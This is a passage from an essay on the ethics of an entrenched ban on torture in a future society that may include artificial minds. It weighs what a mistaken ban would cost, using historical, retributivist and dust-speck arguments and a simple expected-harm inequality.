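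A ban might also fail to protect the victims who need it most. The United States Constitution has forbidden "cruel and unusual punishments" since 1791, but owners continued to whip enslaved people until the 1860s. The clause restrained governments, and the law treated enslaved people as property. A ban that protects only "persons" could leave artificial minds unprotected in the same way.

### What a mistaken ban would cost

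If torture is sometimes justified, a total ban will sometimes have bad results. The worst may be deaths in emergencies, such as when a bomb is hidden and about to go off, though a society with much better ways of gathering information would face such emergencies less often.

If a ban on torture is a mistake because retributivists are right that some criminals deserve torture, those criminals would suffer less than they should, though courts could still imprison them. If it is a mistake because torturing one person is better than letting a vast number of people each get a dust speck in their eye, the ban would leave all those people with a moment's irritation. That might be worse in total, but no single person would have a strong complaint.

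Yudkowsky suggested in 1998 that intensity of experience might be the ultimate good. Even if that were true, a ban on torture would rule out only the value that comes from unwilling victims. People who wanted extreme experiences could still have them, provided they could stop, because torture happens to a being that cannot escape.

A badly drafted ban could do more harm than any of these. Its drafters would have to allow a doctor to set a child's broken leg when there is no anaesthetic, without also allowing an inquisitor who says he is saving a soul. They would also have to decide whether the AI must merely avoid torturing or must search everyone's computers for private torturers.

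One way to weigh these costs is to let *q* be the chance that a ban is mistaken, *M* the harm done by a mistaken ban, and *T* the harm done by wrongly permitting torture. The ban is the better bet if

*qM* < (1 − *q*)*T*.

If *q* is 10%, a mistaken ban would have to do more than nine times as much harm as mistaken permission before we should reject it. Permission that led to endless torture would do enormous harm, but someone who accepts aggregation can always imagine enough beneficiaries to make *M* larger still, as Yudkowsky did with 3^^^3 dust specks. A ban that could be lifted this way would do little to limit a later society.

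A ban that later people could lift would do less harm if it turned out to be mistaken, but they could also lift it for bad reasons.
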